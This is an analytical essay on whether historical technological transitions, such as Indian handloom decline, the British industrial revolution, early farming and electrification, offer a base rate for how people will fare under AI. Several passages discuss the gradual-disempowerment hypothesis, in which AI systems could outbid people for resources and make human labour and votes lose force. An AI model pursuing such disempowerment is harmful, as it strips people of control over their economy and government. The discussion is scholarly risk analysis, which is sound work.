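In 2008 the economists David Clingingsmith and Jeffrey Williamson argued that India's industry declined in two stages with different causes. From about 1760 to 1810, the break-up of the Mughal Empire and a series of droughts reduced harvests. Grain became more expensive, employers had to raise weavers' wages so the weavers could afford food, and Indian cloth lost some of its price advantage abroad. British factories became the main cause only after about 1810, when better machines and cheaper shipping drove down the price of cloth. If this is right, technology caused only part of the decline.

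Tirthankar Roy, a historian of the Indian economy, doubts that traditional industry collapsed as a whole. Hand spinning largely disappeared, but many weavers survived by using cheap machine-made yarn and specialising in cloth that mills made badly, such as saris with elaborate borders. Indian handloom production grew in the early twentieth century. Roy's evidence is strongest for the period after about 1870, so it is less informative about weavers who lost their customers in the 1820s. It does show that some workers can keep their trade even when their industry loses most of its world market.

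The spinners left much less evidence. Most were women who spun at home, often part-time, so officials who listed households by the man's occupation would have missed them. Losing the income from spinning could still have been serious for a poor family.

Politics also influenced the outcome. Britain restricted imports of Indian cloth while its own industry was growing. Later, as India's ruler, it kept Indian duties on British cloth low and would not consider protecting Indian spinners and weavers. An independent Indian government might have protected them for a time, as the United States and several European countries did with their own textile industries. Protection would have made cloth more expensive for everyone else in India, and it might only have delayed the decline.

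### The working horse

Economists sometimes compare workers with horses. Wassily Leontief warned in 1983 that human labour might lose its importance, just as horses had lost theirs to the tractor. Britain had about 3.25 million working horses in 1901, according to Gregory Clark's *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), and fewer than two million by 1924. American farms had about 26 million horses and mules at their peak around the First World War and about 3 million in 1960.

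Clark explains that there was always some price at which a horse could have found work, but that price fell below the cost of its feed. Yet railways had increased the number of horses in the nineteenth century, because people and goods needed transport to and from the stations. A forecaster in 1890 who relied on that record would have wrongly expected the next engine to increase the number of horses too.

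One reply to the comparison between workers and horses is that people can do many more kinds of work. When telephone exchanges automated their switchboards, for example, young women learned to type instead. This reply is weaker if the technology can also learn the new tasks.

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, who study technology and work, made a different reply in 2015. They argued that people, unlike horses, can own shares in the machines that replace them and elect governments that tax the owners. These differences are real, but they don't protect everyone. Most handloom weavers had no vote and owned little beyond their looms. Enslaved people couldn't vote, and the law treated them as property. People with property and a vote were therefore safer in past transitions, but many of those who lost most had little or no property and no vote.

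### Conquest and slavery as political choices

The main objection to this list is that conquest and slavery were political choices. A gin cleans cotton equally well whether free or enslaved people picked it, and a ship can carry traders as easily as soldiers. On this view, the deaths of Indigenous Americans and the expansion of slavery show the cruelty of empires and slaveholders, and should be left out of a record of how people adapt to technology.

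The objection is right that the technology didn't require the outcome. Slavery ended in 1865, and by 1879 the South was growing more cotton than it had in 1859, with the same basic machine. (Many of the growers were former slaves who worked as poor tenants under heavy debts and unfair laws, so the change was smaller than it should have been.)

The argument is less convincing about disease. Nobody in 1492 understood how smallpox spread, and even peaceful merchants would eventually have carried it across the Atlantic. Kinder treatment of the survivors would have saved many lives, but regular contact by ship would probably have caused terrible epidemics under any government.

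Technology can also make a harmful choice possible or profitable. Spain could not have conquered Mexico without ocean-going ships, and the cotton gin gave planters a reason to force enslaved people to move hundreds of miles inland. Part of a forecaster's task is to find out what people usually do with such opportunities, and removing every case in which they chose badly assumes that they will choose well next time.

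The good outcomes were also political. Acemoglu and Johnson say of the harsh conditions in early British factories, "These were choices." They also attribute the improvement after about 1850 partly to choices. Engineers and employers developed technologies that gave workers new tasks, more men gained the vote, and trade unions won the right to negotiate. Anyone who excludes slavery because politicians and planters chose it should also exclude British workers' later gains, which would leave few successes. Keeping both and recording the political conditions of each case is more consistent.

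### A base rate of institutions

If politics decides how displaced groups fare, the base rate should be how often people came through displacement when they could vote, own property, organise and change jobs, rather than how often they adapted to steam or electricity. The table sorts the cases by the group's legal position and by what happened to demand for its labour. It includes the cotton spinners of Lancashire because they did better than most.

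| Group | Legal and political position | Demand for their labour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lancashire hand spinners | Free to change jobs, no vote | Fell in spinning, rose in weaving | Many found work |
| British handloom weavers | Free to change jobs, few could vote | Fell, with few other jobs | Real earnings more than halved |
| Operators already in the job | Free to change jobs, could vote from 1920 | Fell, rose in other work | Some left work or took lower-paid jobs |
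| Young women after the operators | Same | Rose in other work | Employment held up |
| Enslaved Americans | No freedom, no vote | Rose | Owners took the gains |
| Indigenous Americans | Little protection under colonial rule | Colonists demanded forced labour | Population fell by about 90 percent |
| Indian hand spinners | No say in tariffs | Fell | Trade largely disappeared |

The right to vote only partly explains how displaced groups fared. Hand spinners and handloom weavers were equally powerless in Parliament, but one group found new work while the other became destitute. Older and younger telephone workers lived under the same laws but fared differently because of age and training. Demand for labour can't be the whole explanation either, since enslaved cotton pickers were in very high demand but couldn't leave. The groups that did best were free to change employers and had other jobs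 available. This fits Acemoglu and Johnson's view that shared gains depend on both technology and power, though seven cases are too few to test it properly.

Workers in today's democracies will probably do somewhat better than the weavers because they have votes, unemployment insurance and the right to join a union. But the table contains little evidence of how much these protections help. The telephone operators are the only group in it that had most of them, and even they had little unemployment insurance. Some of the women already in the job still ended up with lower-paid work or none. A good base rate for workers with these protections would need many more cases from countries with broad voting rights and a welfare state, including lesser-known occupations that disappeared.

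Institutions are also difficult to use in forecasting the effects of AI because British workers gained the vote and legal unions while employers still needed them. A strike is effective only if the employer can't easily do without the strikers. Under Kulveit and colleagues' hypothesis of gradual disempowerment, political rights could lose much of their force once states and firms no longer depend on human labour. Pensioners are some evidence against this, because in many democracies they keep both their incomes and their influence long after they stop working. But taxes on other people's work pay for much of their support, and most of them have children or friends who still have jobs. None of the displaced groups lived in an economy that had stopped needing human labour, so their history can't settle whether political rights would be enough to protect people in one.

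## What counts as successful adaptation?

British workers in 1840 produced far more than their grandparents had in 1780, but historians have argued ever since about how much better off they were. The answer depends on the outcome variable (the measure used to judge a transition), and there are at least seven candidates.

| Outcome variable | Usual measure | How far back the data go |
|---|---|---|
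| Survival | Number of people | Rough estimates from prehistory, British censuses from 1801 |
| Output per head | Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of all goods and services produced, divided by population | England from 1270, most countries much later |
| Real wages | Money wages divided by the cost of living | England from the 1260s |
| Health | Life expectancy, adult height | English parish registers from the 16th century, skeletons for much longer |
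| Distribution | Inequality of incomes, or labour's share of national income | Rough tables of English incomes by class from 1688 |
| Political voice | Share of people who can vote or who live in a democracy | Most independent countries from 1800 |
| Influence over the direction of society | No agreed measure | No long series |

Employment could be another measure of success, and past transitions did well by it. Kishtainy points out that 200 years of new technology have not led to ever-rising unemployment. But people can have work and still be badly off, as enslaved cotton pickers and the last handloom weavers were.

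### Wages and output in industrial Britain

Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared British output per worker with the average real wage. Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90 percent and real wages by 123 percent. He named the earlier period after Friedrich Engels, whose 1845 book described the poverty of English factory towns.

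Allen attributes the lag in wages to new machinery, which made capital more valuable. The profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to more than 20 percent by the middle of the nineteenth. Owners saved and invested part of these profits, but for decades they could not build machines, houses and railways as fast as the new technology required. Wages began to keep pace with output once investment had caught up.

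He tested this with a mathematical model of the economy. When he held technical progress at its pre-industrial rate, neither output nor inequality grew. When he kept the technical progress but removed population growth, wages rose almost as fast as output. In his account, the pause needed both new technology and a fast-growing population that had to be housed and equipped.

The size of the wage increase is disputed. The 12 percent figure comes from Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998). Feinstein compiled new estimates of earnings and prices, then adjusted them for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns. He concluded that an average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s.

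Gregory Clark is much more optimistic. He built a different price index, which makes wages grow faster, and he estimates slower economic growth than others do. On his figures, workers gained more from the industrial revolution than owners did. Allen replies that some of Clark's changes to the price index made it worse, and that an index combining the best of both is much closer to Feinstein's. He also objects to Clark's use of rents from new leases, which exceed average rents when prices are rising. He adds that even Clark's wage series includes a pause in growth.

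Most of these estimates multiply a labourer's daily wage by 250 to get a year's income, but nobody knows whether labourers really worked 250 days. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018) questioned this assumption in *Unreal wages?* and instead collected records of 6,800 payments to English workers hired by the year between 1260 and 1850. Many of these workers also received food and lodging, so they added the price of a standard basket of food, fuel, clothing and rent to the workers' pay.

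Comparing annual and daily pay gives an estimate of how many days people worked each year. If a man hired for a year received the equivalent of 300 shillings, and a day labourer earned one shilling a day, the labourer had to work 300 days to match him. This assumes that workers could move freely between the two kinds of job, so that neither paid better over a year. By this estimate, the working year grew from less than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 during the industrial revolution.

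Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, compared the rival series. (Allen's own series gives a larger rise than the Feinstein figure he quoted.)

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12 percent |
| Allen | 18 percent |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35 percent |
| Clark | 46.5 percent |

Crafts also found that Allen's sources imply a rise in output per worker of 39 percent, not 46. That makes the pause large on Feinstein's figures and small on those of Humphries and Weisdorf, while on Clark's figures wages outgrew output. Crafts saw no good reason to prefer either of the two optimistic series. Humphries and Weisdorf say that workers probably made their gains by working more days a year. A labourer whose daily wage stays the same earns 20 percent more if he works 300 days instead of 250, but he gives up 50 days of his own time.

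### Did labour's share of income fall?

Crafts then showed that workers could fall behind without losing any of their share of national income, because what they bought differed from what the economy produced.

Suppose a mill worker earns 10 pence a day, a yard of cloth costs 10 pence and a loaf of bread costs 5. The price of cloth then halves, while the wage and the price of bread stay the same. The mill owner must now sell two yards of cloth instead of one to pay the worker for a day, so the wage has doubled when measured in cloth. But a worker who spends the whole wage on bread can still buy only two loaves.

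Something like this happened in Britain, where manufactured goods became much cheaper. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker rose by 44 percent. Wages rose by 40 percent when adjusted for the prices of what the economy produced, but by only 27 percent when adjusted for the prices of what workers bought.

Labour's share of national income depends on the wage in terms of what the economy produces. It is

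labour's share = (w/p) ÷ (Y/L),

where w is the average money wage, p is the price level of everything produced, Y is real output and L is the number of workers. Crafts started from a share of 55.8 percent in 1800. By 1840 w/p had risen by 34.2 percent and Y/L by 26.5 percent, so labour's share was 55.8 × 1.342 ÷ 1.265, or about 59 percent. Allen had put it at 49 percent, because the price data he needed did not yet exist and he used the cost of living instead. On Crafts's figures, the growing share of profits came mainly at the expense of landowners.

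This seems to be the better estimate of labour's share because it uses the right prices. But it does not mean that workers in 1840 were better off, since they still had to pay for bread.

The dispute has revived with AI. Slugger O'Toole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels' Pause* (2026), a post on a Northern Irish politics blog, repeats the 46 and 12 percent figures as a warning, but mislabels output per worker as GDP per person. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours rapid innovation, takes the other side. It cites research in which labour's share changed little, which is a good point. It also lists poor harvests and war debts that held incomes down, but these help explain slow wage growth rather than disprove it. Finally, it advises readers to distrust the phrase "Engels'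 pause" because of what later communists did, which has no bearing on what anyone earned.

The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) blames war and tariffs on imported grain for making food expensive. It concludes that the "villains of the Industrial Revolution were politicians, not machines." This fits the gap that Crafts found between the two kinds of real wage. Allen also considered wars, harvests and tariffs, but thought them incidental because his model reproduced the pause without them. His model is weaker support for that view than it was in 2009, since Crafts has revised the figures it was built to match. For a count of outcomes, though, the cause doesn't matter much, because expensive food made families poorer either way.

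### Hours, height and city deaths

*Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* (2026), a Financial Times column, argues that wage data are the wrong place to look. It cites E. P. Thompson's observation that some of the bitterest conflicts of the time were about matters other than the cost of living, such as health, child labour and independence. It also cites the historian Benjamin Schneider's research on hand spinning, which employed nearly one in six women and children before machines eliminated it. Many of the women could then find only seasonal farm work, though spinners in Lancashire fared better because they could often move into weaving. Data on men's wages would not show the income a family lost when the wife could no longer earn money from spinning.

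Health is at least as important as pay, and the national figures for it are fairly good. Life expectancy at birth in England rose by about five years between 1760 and 1800, and then stayed at around 40 until 1850. The local figures are much worse. Maw, in *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?*, gives these estimates for about 1840:

| Place | Life expectancy at birth |
|---|---|
| Manchester | 25 |
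| Liverpool | 26 |
| Glasgow | 27 |
| Bristol | 29 |
| Leeds | 35 |
| Birmingham | 36 |
| London | 37 |
| Rural Surrey | 45 |

Maw reports that wages, by contrast, grew quickly in the industrial north from about 1770 and hardly at all in the rural south. A farm labourer who moved from Surrey to Manchester would probably have earned more, but his children would have been much more likely to die young. To judge whether such a move was a success, we have to weigh income against years of life.

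A national average can also change because people move. Suppose life expectancy is 45 in the countryside and 30 in cities. If a fifth of the population lives in cities, the national average is 42. If that share rises to two-fifths, the average falls to 39, although neither place has become less healthy. The flat national figure after 1800 may therefore hide improvements within some places as well as terrible conditions in others.

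British men also appear to have become shorter on average during the industrial revolution. Adult height reflects food and disease in childhood, so this suggests children's health got worse. But the evidence comes largely from military recruits and people receiving charity. If better civilian jobs drew taller, healthier men away from the army, recruits could have become shorter even if the whole population did not.

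The economic historians Daniel Gallardo-Albarrán and Herman de Jong combined several of these measures into one, using standard economic theory to weigh real wages, life expectancy, working hours and income inequality (Gallardo-Albarrán 2022, *Industrialization, health and human welfare*). Annual working time rose 28 percent, from roughly 2,500 hours to 3,200, so a worker's yearly income had to rise by as much just to keep hourly pay constant.

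Between 1760 and 1800, the benefit of longer lives outweighed a fall in real wages, but longer hours and rising inequality more than offset this gain, so overall welfare fell by about 0.3 percent a year. It then rose by about 0.7 percent a year until 1850, mainly because wages increased while hours and inequality stopped rising. If these rates compound, welfare was about 11 percent below its 1760 level in 1800 and about a quarter above it in 1850. Over the whole period, better health contributed more to welfare than higher wages did.

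A combined measure is useful because researchers must state how much they value one benefit relative to another. Someone who valued leisure or equality more would get a different total from the same data. Gallardo Albarrán acknowledges that this measure omits education, pollution and the discipline of factory work. It also omits the right to vote.

### Was steam a fair test?

Much of this argument assumes that Britain is an example of what a powerful new technology does to workers. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, rejects the assumption. He concludes that the industrial revolution is "not a template" for a general-purpose technology doing serious harm to workers' living standards, because steam power had very little effect on the economy until late in the period. His earlier calculations of how much it added to the growth of output per worker were:

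| Period | Steam's contribution, percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.41 |

Early steam engines burned so much coal that few industries could use them profitably. Textiles, metals and machine-making, the industries people associate with the industrial revolution, still employed only 13.4 percent of workers in 1851. In a University of Sussex summary, *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), Crafts attributes slow wage growth to slow productivity growth, which left little extra output to share, rather than to machines taking jobs.

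Population growth also held down wages. Crafts and Mills estimate that before 1760 wages fell if the population grew faster than about 0.4 percent a year, and that this limit then rose to 1.5 percent. Between 1770 and 1820 the population grew by 1.13 percent a year. Crafts calculates that growth that fast would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries, but over this period they rose by about 12 percent. Allen judges success by whether wages kept up with output. Crafts instead compares how workers fared with how they would have fared without the new technology, and by that standard Britain did rather well.

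His argument is persuasive about averages, and he accepts that mechanisation devastated some groups. It should also make optimists more cautious. If steam had barely affected most workers by 1830, then their modest wage gains are poor evidence that people can adapt to a technology that affects most jobs at once. Crafts himself expects AI to raise productivity sooner than steam did. Britain before 1830 is therefore a weak precedent for either side, at least if the question is about steam and wages. (Allen's argument concerns machinery in general, including spinning machines that ran on water power.)

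### How available data define success

Britain has unusually good records. For the whole world over thousands of years, researchers have far less choice. Luke Muehlhauser, in *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, looked for measures of human well-being that went back to about 1000 BC. Muehlhauser was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, though he published this as a personal project. He settled on six:

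- life expectancy at birth
- GDP per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- energy used per person, including food and fuel
- war-making capacity, as a proxy for technological power
- the share of people living in a democracy

All six measures changed little for almost 3,000 years and then improved sharply after about 1800. Global life expectancy probably varied by about five years before industrialisation and has risen by about 36 years since. World GDP per person was between about $90 and $200 until 1800 and had reached $6,539 by 2000, in 1990 dollars. Muehlhauser found no other change of remotely similar size in recorded history, though he left out the beginnings of farming for lack of data.

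This is strong evidence that people today are, on average, much healthier and richer than their ancestors. He also wanted to measure subjective well-being, which includes happiness and a sense of purpose, and social well-being, such as trust and friendship, but he found no usable long-run data on either. He thought the share of people who were not enslaved might be the best measure of political freedom, but he gave up on it because the records were poor and slavery took so many forms that it was hard to decide whom to count.

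That gap could affect the conclusion. In the American South, cotton output and the number of enslaved people rose together for decades, so freedom did not always increase with production. The democracy series could not fill the gap because the database he used begins in 1800. He entered zero for every earlier year, which he acknowledges is somewhat inaccurate.

Some of the measures that remained are also odd choices for judging how people fared. Muehlhauser includes war-making capacity on the grounds that a country able to send bombers across the world can also send medicine. But military power mainly benefits those who hold it. When European armies acquired better guns, this measure rose, while the people they conquered were worse off.

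Survival as a measure of success also depends on which events are included. Muehlhauser listed the deadliest catastrophes in recorded history and estimated that the worst, the Black Death, killed 9.7 percent of the world's population. He considered only events that lasted three decades or less, so his list omits the deaths of Indigenous Americans after 1492, which took place over about a century. Koch and colleagues estimate that 54.5 million died, which would be roughly a tenth of everyone then alive.

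Muehlhauser explains his choices openly and in unusual detail, but problems arise when other people repeat his result without the explanation. Governments and landowners kept records of taxes, wages and harvests because they needed them, but nobody needed to record whether villagers felt in control of their lives. Researchers use the numbers that survive, and readers then treat a rise in those numbers as proof that society adapted, which effectively gives the variables with no data a weight of zero.

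### Rising output and falling influence

Influence is the missing variable that matters most for the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two forms of economic disempowerment, one of which would be hard to detect with the usual measures.

In relative disempowerment, people remain well off but lose their share of economic influence. American consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in their economy, so businesses mostly make what people want. If AI systems increased the economy's output tenfold, from 100 units to 1,000, while people's consumption doubled from 70 units to 140, everyone could be twice as rich, but consumers would account for only 14 percent of spending. Most of the economy might be building computers and power stations for purposes that no person had chosen. People could live on dividends or government payments even if the share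 of income paid for human work fell almost to zero.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable. Businesses might also stop maintaining the supply chains people rely on, because serving AI systems is more profitable. In a mild parallel, Britain's economy grew while bread stayed expensive, and total output barely reflected the hardship this caused poor families.

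Absolute disempowerment would eventually show up as falling consumption and worse health. Relative disempowerment could go undetected by all of Muehlhauser's measures. GDP, energy use and war-making capacity would all rise, poverty might fall, and life expectancy might increase. The share of people living in democracies could stay the same, because elections could continue after governments had stopped depending on voters.

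Kulveit and colleagues would call this outcome an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer direct most resources towards its own ends. Someone who cares only about living standards might call it good, since people in the example are twice as rich. But without influence, those people would stay comfortable only while whoever or whatever controlled the economy continued to provide for them, and they would have little means of objecting if that changed.

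### Indicators of influence

We can't measure influence directly, but three indicators would provide some evidence about it.

The first is labour's share of national income, a rough guide to how much the economy needs human work. Kulveit and colleagues report that it has stayed at around 60 percent in the United States for over a century, so a long fall well below that would be unusual. A moderate fall could be a false alarm. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that labour's share in England dropped from over 80 percent in the late sixteenth century to less than 60 percent during early industrialisation, then recovered to about 65 percent. People could also have plenty of influence despite a small labour share if most of them owned the machines.

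The share of adults who can vote is easier to measure, but a government can hold elections and ignore the result. It would help to check whether laws change when large numbers of people demand it. In 1839 the Chartists, who campaigned for all men to have the vote, presented Parliament with a petition with about 1.3 million signatures. The House of Commons voted 235 to 46 not to consider it.

Governments also have a reason to listen to the people who pay for them, so the third indicator is the share of public revenue that comes from people's earnings and purchases. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about states funded by AI profits, governments would become less responsive as this share fell. Countries with large oil revenues are a partial test. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that they tended to be less democratic, although Norway, a democracy before it found oil, has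 remained one.

Britain shows why no single indicator is enough. Parliament abolished income tax in 1816 and did not bring it back until 1842. In between, most government revenue came from duties on goods that ordinary families bought, such as tea, sugar, tobacco and alcohol. The state depended heavily on people who mostly could not vote, yet it refused to read their petition. This dependence gave them some leverage, but they took decades to turn it into rights.

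### Coding Britain in 1840

The table below compares Britain in about 1840 with Britain in 1780. A "yes" means that the credible estimates agree on an improvement.

| Outcome variable | Britain in about 1840 | Better than in 1780? |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | About 18.5 million people, and growing | Yes |
| Output per head | Output per worker up by nearly 40 percent | Yes |
| Real wages | Up by 12 to 47 percent, with longer working hours | Yes, but perhaps only slightly |
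| Health | Life expectancy of about 40 nationally and 25 in Manchester; men had become shorter | Mixed |
| Distribution | Labour's share somewhere between 49 and 65 percent | Disputed |
| Political voice | About one man in five could vote in England and Wales, and no women | Slightly |
| Influence over the direction of society | The economy and the state needed ordinary people, who had little formal say | No agreed measure |

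A historian who judges by output would record a success, while one who requires a clear improvement in every row would record a failure, though several rows would look better by 1900. Neither result is much evidence about gradual disempowerment, because although workers in 1840 had little influence compared with landowners and employers, those were people too, and no machine could have taken over their decisions.

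## How does the time window change the verdict?

Changing the start or end date of the time window can reverse the verdict on a transition, even when people agree on the unit of analysis and the outcome variable. Farming is a good first case because people have lived with its results for so long.

### Farming and health

In a 1984 survey of 21 societies that took up farming, researchers found that health had declined in 19. Mummert, Esche and colleagues (2011), in *Stature and robusticity during the agricultural transition*, reviewed the studies published since then, most of which found that adults became shorter as their society relied more on farming. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* suggests some reasons. Early farmers ate a narrower range of nutrients and faced a higher risk of famine, and life in permanent villages exposed them to more infections.

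Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe. They estimated these average heights:

| Period | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Last foragers, about 7100–5800 BC | 171.2 cm | 157.5 cm |
| Early farmers, about 5300–4600 BC | 163.4 cm | 152.0 cm |
| Bronze Age, about 2300–1450 BC | 164.6 cm | 154.4 cm |
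| Iron Age, about 850 BC–AD 100 | 163.5 cm | 152.8 cm |
| Early Middle Ages, about AD 800–850 | 166.6 cm | 158.5 cm |

These figures support opposite verdicts depending on the dates compared. Medieval men were about 3 cm taller than the early farmers but 4.5 cm shorter than the foragers, so the result for men depends on the start date. For women it depends on the end date, because Iron Age women were nearly 5 cm shorter than the foragers, while ninth-century women were 1 cm taller.

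However, the foragers in this sample were unusual. They lived beside the Danube in a gorge with plenty of fish, and seem to have been taller than foragers in western Europe. Some of the later changes may also reflect migration, because the medieval skeletons belonged to Slavs whose ancestors had arrived a few centuries earlier.

Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues (2022), in *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation*, tried to separate the effects of genes on height from those of living conditions. They used 167 prehistoric Europeans for whom they had both DNA and a height estimate from the long bones. For each person, they added up the small effects of many genetic variants associated with height in modern Europeans, then compared the height this score predicted with the bone-based estimate.

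Relative to the height their genes predicted, early farmers were 3.8 cm shorter than the foragers before them. People then grew taller in each later period, and by the Iron Age they had regained 3.3 cm. But the genetic score for height explained only about 8 percent of the variation, and the sample included only 23 foragers. When the researchers also adjusted for each person's overall ancestry, the gap shrank to 2.8 cm, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). They think this adjustment overcorrects, because ancestry and the height score overlap, but they still advise caution.

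Other studies complicate the link between farming and shorter height. Marciniak and colleagues report that a larger study, which mostly took its DNA and height estimates from different people, found similar heights among the last foragers and the first farmers in Europe. *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions* (Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues, 2023) found that people in some regions were getting shorter before farming began. Height stayed stable in the Levant and China, where people domesticated plants and animals themselves and combined farming with foraging for a long time. Mummert told EarthSky that settling in one place, and not necessarily farming, could have made some populations shorter. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* suggests that early farmers' bodies may have put energy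 into having more children at the expense of growth, so their smaller size may not be purely a sign of bad health.

Signs of illness on bones and teeth are even harder to interpret than height. *From Optimism to Opportunity* (McFadden, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the osteological paradox, in which a healthier population can leave sicker-looking skeletons. Suppose a disease strikes 100 children in each of two villages. In the poorer village, 80 die before the disease marks their bones and 20 survive with marks. In the richer village, 20 die before it marks their bones and 80 survive with marks. Archaeologists would later find four times as many marked skeletons in the richer village.

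In Marciniak and colleagues' sample, 14 of 18 early farmers had at least one such mark, but so did 12 of 13 people from the Bronze Age, when height had largely recovered. Overall, the evidence suggests that farming made people less healthy in many places, particularly in Europe, but the size of the effect is uncertain and some regions may have been unaffected.

### Ten thousand years without clear improvement

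Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, looked at a wider range of measures in a series of blog posts. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, he complains that most evidence of progress starts very late. He counted 73 charts in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that argues life has improved. Only six begin before 1700, and only one before 1300.

He himself guesses, in *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, that life got noticeably worse with farming. He thinks most foragers lived in small, mobile groups with little formal hierarchy, whereas settled societies were more likely to have powerful rulers and slaves. Violent deaths may have roughly doubled. He found no clear benefit to the average person, since children seem to have died about as often as before.

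Karnofsky calls the several thousand years up to about 1300 the "mystery period" because there is so little data. Over the following centuries, the murder rate fell in Europe and some other things improved. Clear gains on most measures came only in the last two hundred years or so, when poverty, hunger and child deaths all fell. In *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?*, he estimates from modern foraging societies that about 35 percent of forager children died before the age of 15. In rich countries today the figure is below 1 percent. He concludes that life is now better than it has ever been, including before farming.

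If he is right, farming was bad for people for thousands of years, though it looks good from today. A verdict based only on conditions at the end date leaves out everyone who lived in between, who by the usual estimates are most of the people ever born.

Karnofsky says he could easily change his mind. Some archaeologists put prehistoric life expectancy at about 20 years, while studies of modern foragers suggest about 35. If the lower figure is right, health may have improved slowly throughout history. Karnofsky based his much simplified chart of human well-being mostly on income per person, but he treated mobile, egalitarian foragers as if they had four times their actual income, an adjustment he calls somewhat arbitrary. The chart therefore isn't independent evidence that life got worse.

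### Electricity in 1900

A short time window can also make the verdict too harsh. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford, replied that electricity had once shown a similar pattern. In *Computer And Dynamo*, David (1989) stressed that judging what computers do for productivity requires a long enough time frame.

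Anyone judging electricity in 1900 would have concluded that it had done very little for industry. The first power stations had opened in about 1880. By 1900 only 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT*, an essay on David's work. Another summary, *The Dynamo & the Computer*, says that the motors' share reached 50 percent in about 1920 and that the main productivity gains came soon afterwards.

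David's explanation was that factory owners had to reorganise before they could benefit. Many had little reason to scrap steam-powered factories that already worked well enough. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, simply replacing the steam engine with an electric motor gained owners almost nothing. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which also let them put up lighter, single-storey buildings.

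This account has critics. *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?* found no general boost from electric power across five countries, so the American surge of the 1920s may be a poor guide elsewhere. David, in *Understanding digital technology's evolution*, later defended the comparison against people who thought computers and electricity had little in common. But whatever electricity eventually contributed, 1900 was too early to judge it, because over 95 percent of factory power still came from other sources.

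Some of the harm took just as long to appear. Most of the telephone operators who lost their jobs to automatic switches lost them after 1920, so a verdict in 1900 would have left them out too.

A longer window can still end at a misleading moment. American output per head fell by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so electricity would look much worse after 53 years than after 49, though few people blame it for the Great Depression. Averaging results over about ten years around the end date would make the verdict depend less on such events.

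David's example is a good reason for patience, but optimists should say in advance how long they expect to wait. Otherwise they can always say that the benefits are still coming, and no evidence could count against them.

### Is democracy normal?

The start date matters especially for political power. In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) points out that states have existed for about 5,000 years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two centuries. In a window that opens in 1800, democracy spreads to much of the world, despite a serious setback in the middle, but in one that opens in 3000 BC, it is common for only about 4 percent of the time.

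Trends that last a couple of centuries often reverse. Examples include ancient Greek democracy and the European enthusiasm for witch hunting, which took off in the sixteenth century and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Garfinkel concludes that democracy is more likely than not to decline substantially in the long run.

His examples show that such reversals happen, but not how often. He also mentions trends that have lasted much longer, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam. To calculate a base rate, we would need a list of social trends that had lasted 200 years, chosen without regard to what happened next, and nobody seems to have compiled one. Historians may also have recorded fewer of the trends that died out early.

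The window could start even earlier. Humans have existed for roughly 300,000 years, and states for less than 2 percent of that time. If Karnofsky is right about early foragers, living under a powerful ruler is the exception over that whole period. A small band without a chief isn't a democracy, though, and he thinks women in most foraging societies had little say. So popular government looks normal if the window starts in 1800, dictatorship looks normal if it starts in 3000 BC, and both look recent if it starts 300,000 years ago.

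To choose between these windows, we need a theory of why democracy spread. Garfinkel uses one from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. When most wealth was land, the rich had good reason to fear that voters would divide it up. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Publicly funded schools also gave industrialists better workers. Meanwhile, crowded cities and mass armies made it more dangerous to refuse people the vote. *Retooling to help democracy revive* (Dizikes, 2026), an article about Acemoglu's latest book, likewise describes political participation growing with the industrial economy.

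If the conditions that made democracy possible continue, the centuries before 1800 are a poor guide to the future, because they lacked those conditions. But Garfinkel expects automation to remove many of them. Strikes would lose their force if machines did the work, and protests might lose theirs if machines could suppress them. The longer window would then be the better guide.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, makes a similar argument in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He calls liberal democracy a historical "aberration" that emerged because states needed educated, free citizens to compete economically and militarily.

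The theory is plausible but incomplete. India has been a democracy for most of the time since independence in 1947, when the great majority of its people still lived by farming. Garfinkel accepts that the theory can't explain many cases and neglects culture. A forecaster who isn't sure of the theory should give both windows some weight and not treat the rise of democracy since 1800 as a settled success.

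### Transitions that aren't over

Computers and the internet are censored cases, meaning their final outcomes are unknown. Jovanovic and Rousseau date the start of the information technology era to 1971, so it is now about as old as the electrical era was in 1949. Many people count computers as a success because nothing disastrous has happened so far. This makes the success rate too high, because it counts any cases that will fail later as successes.

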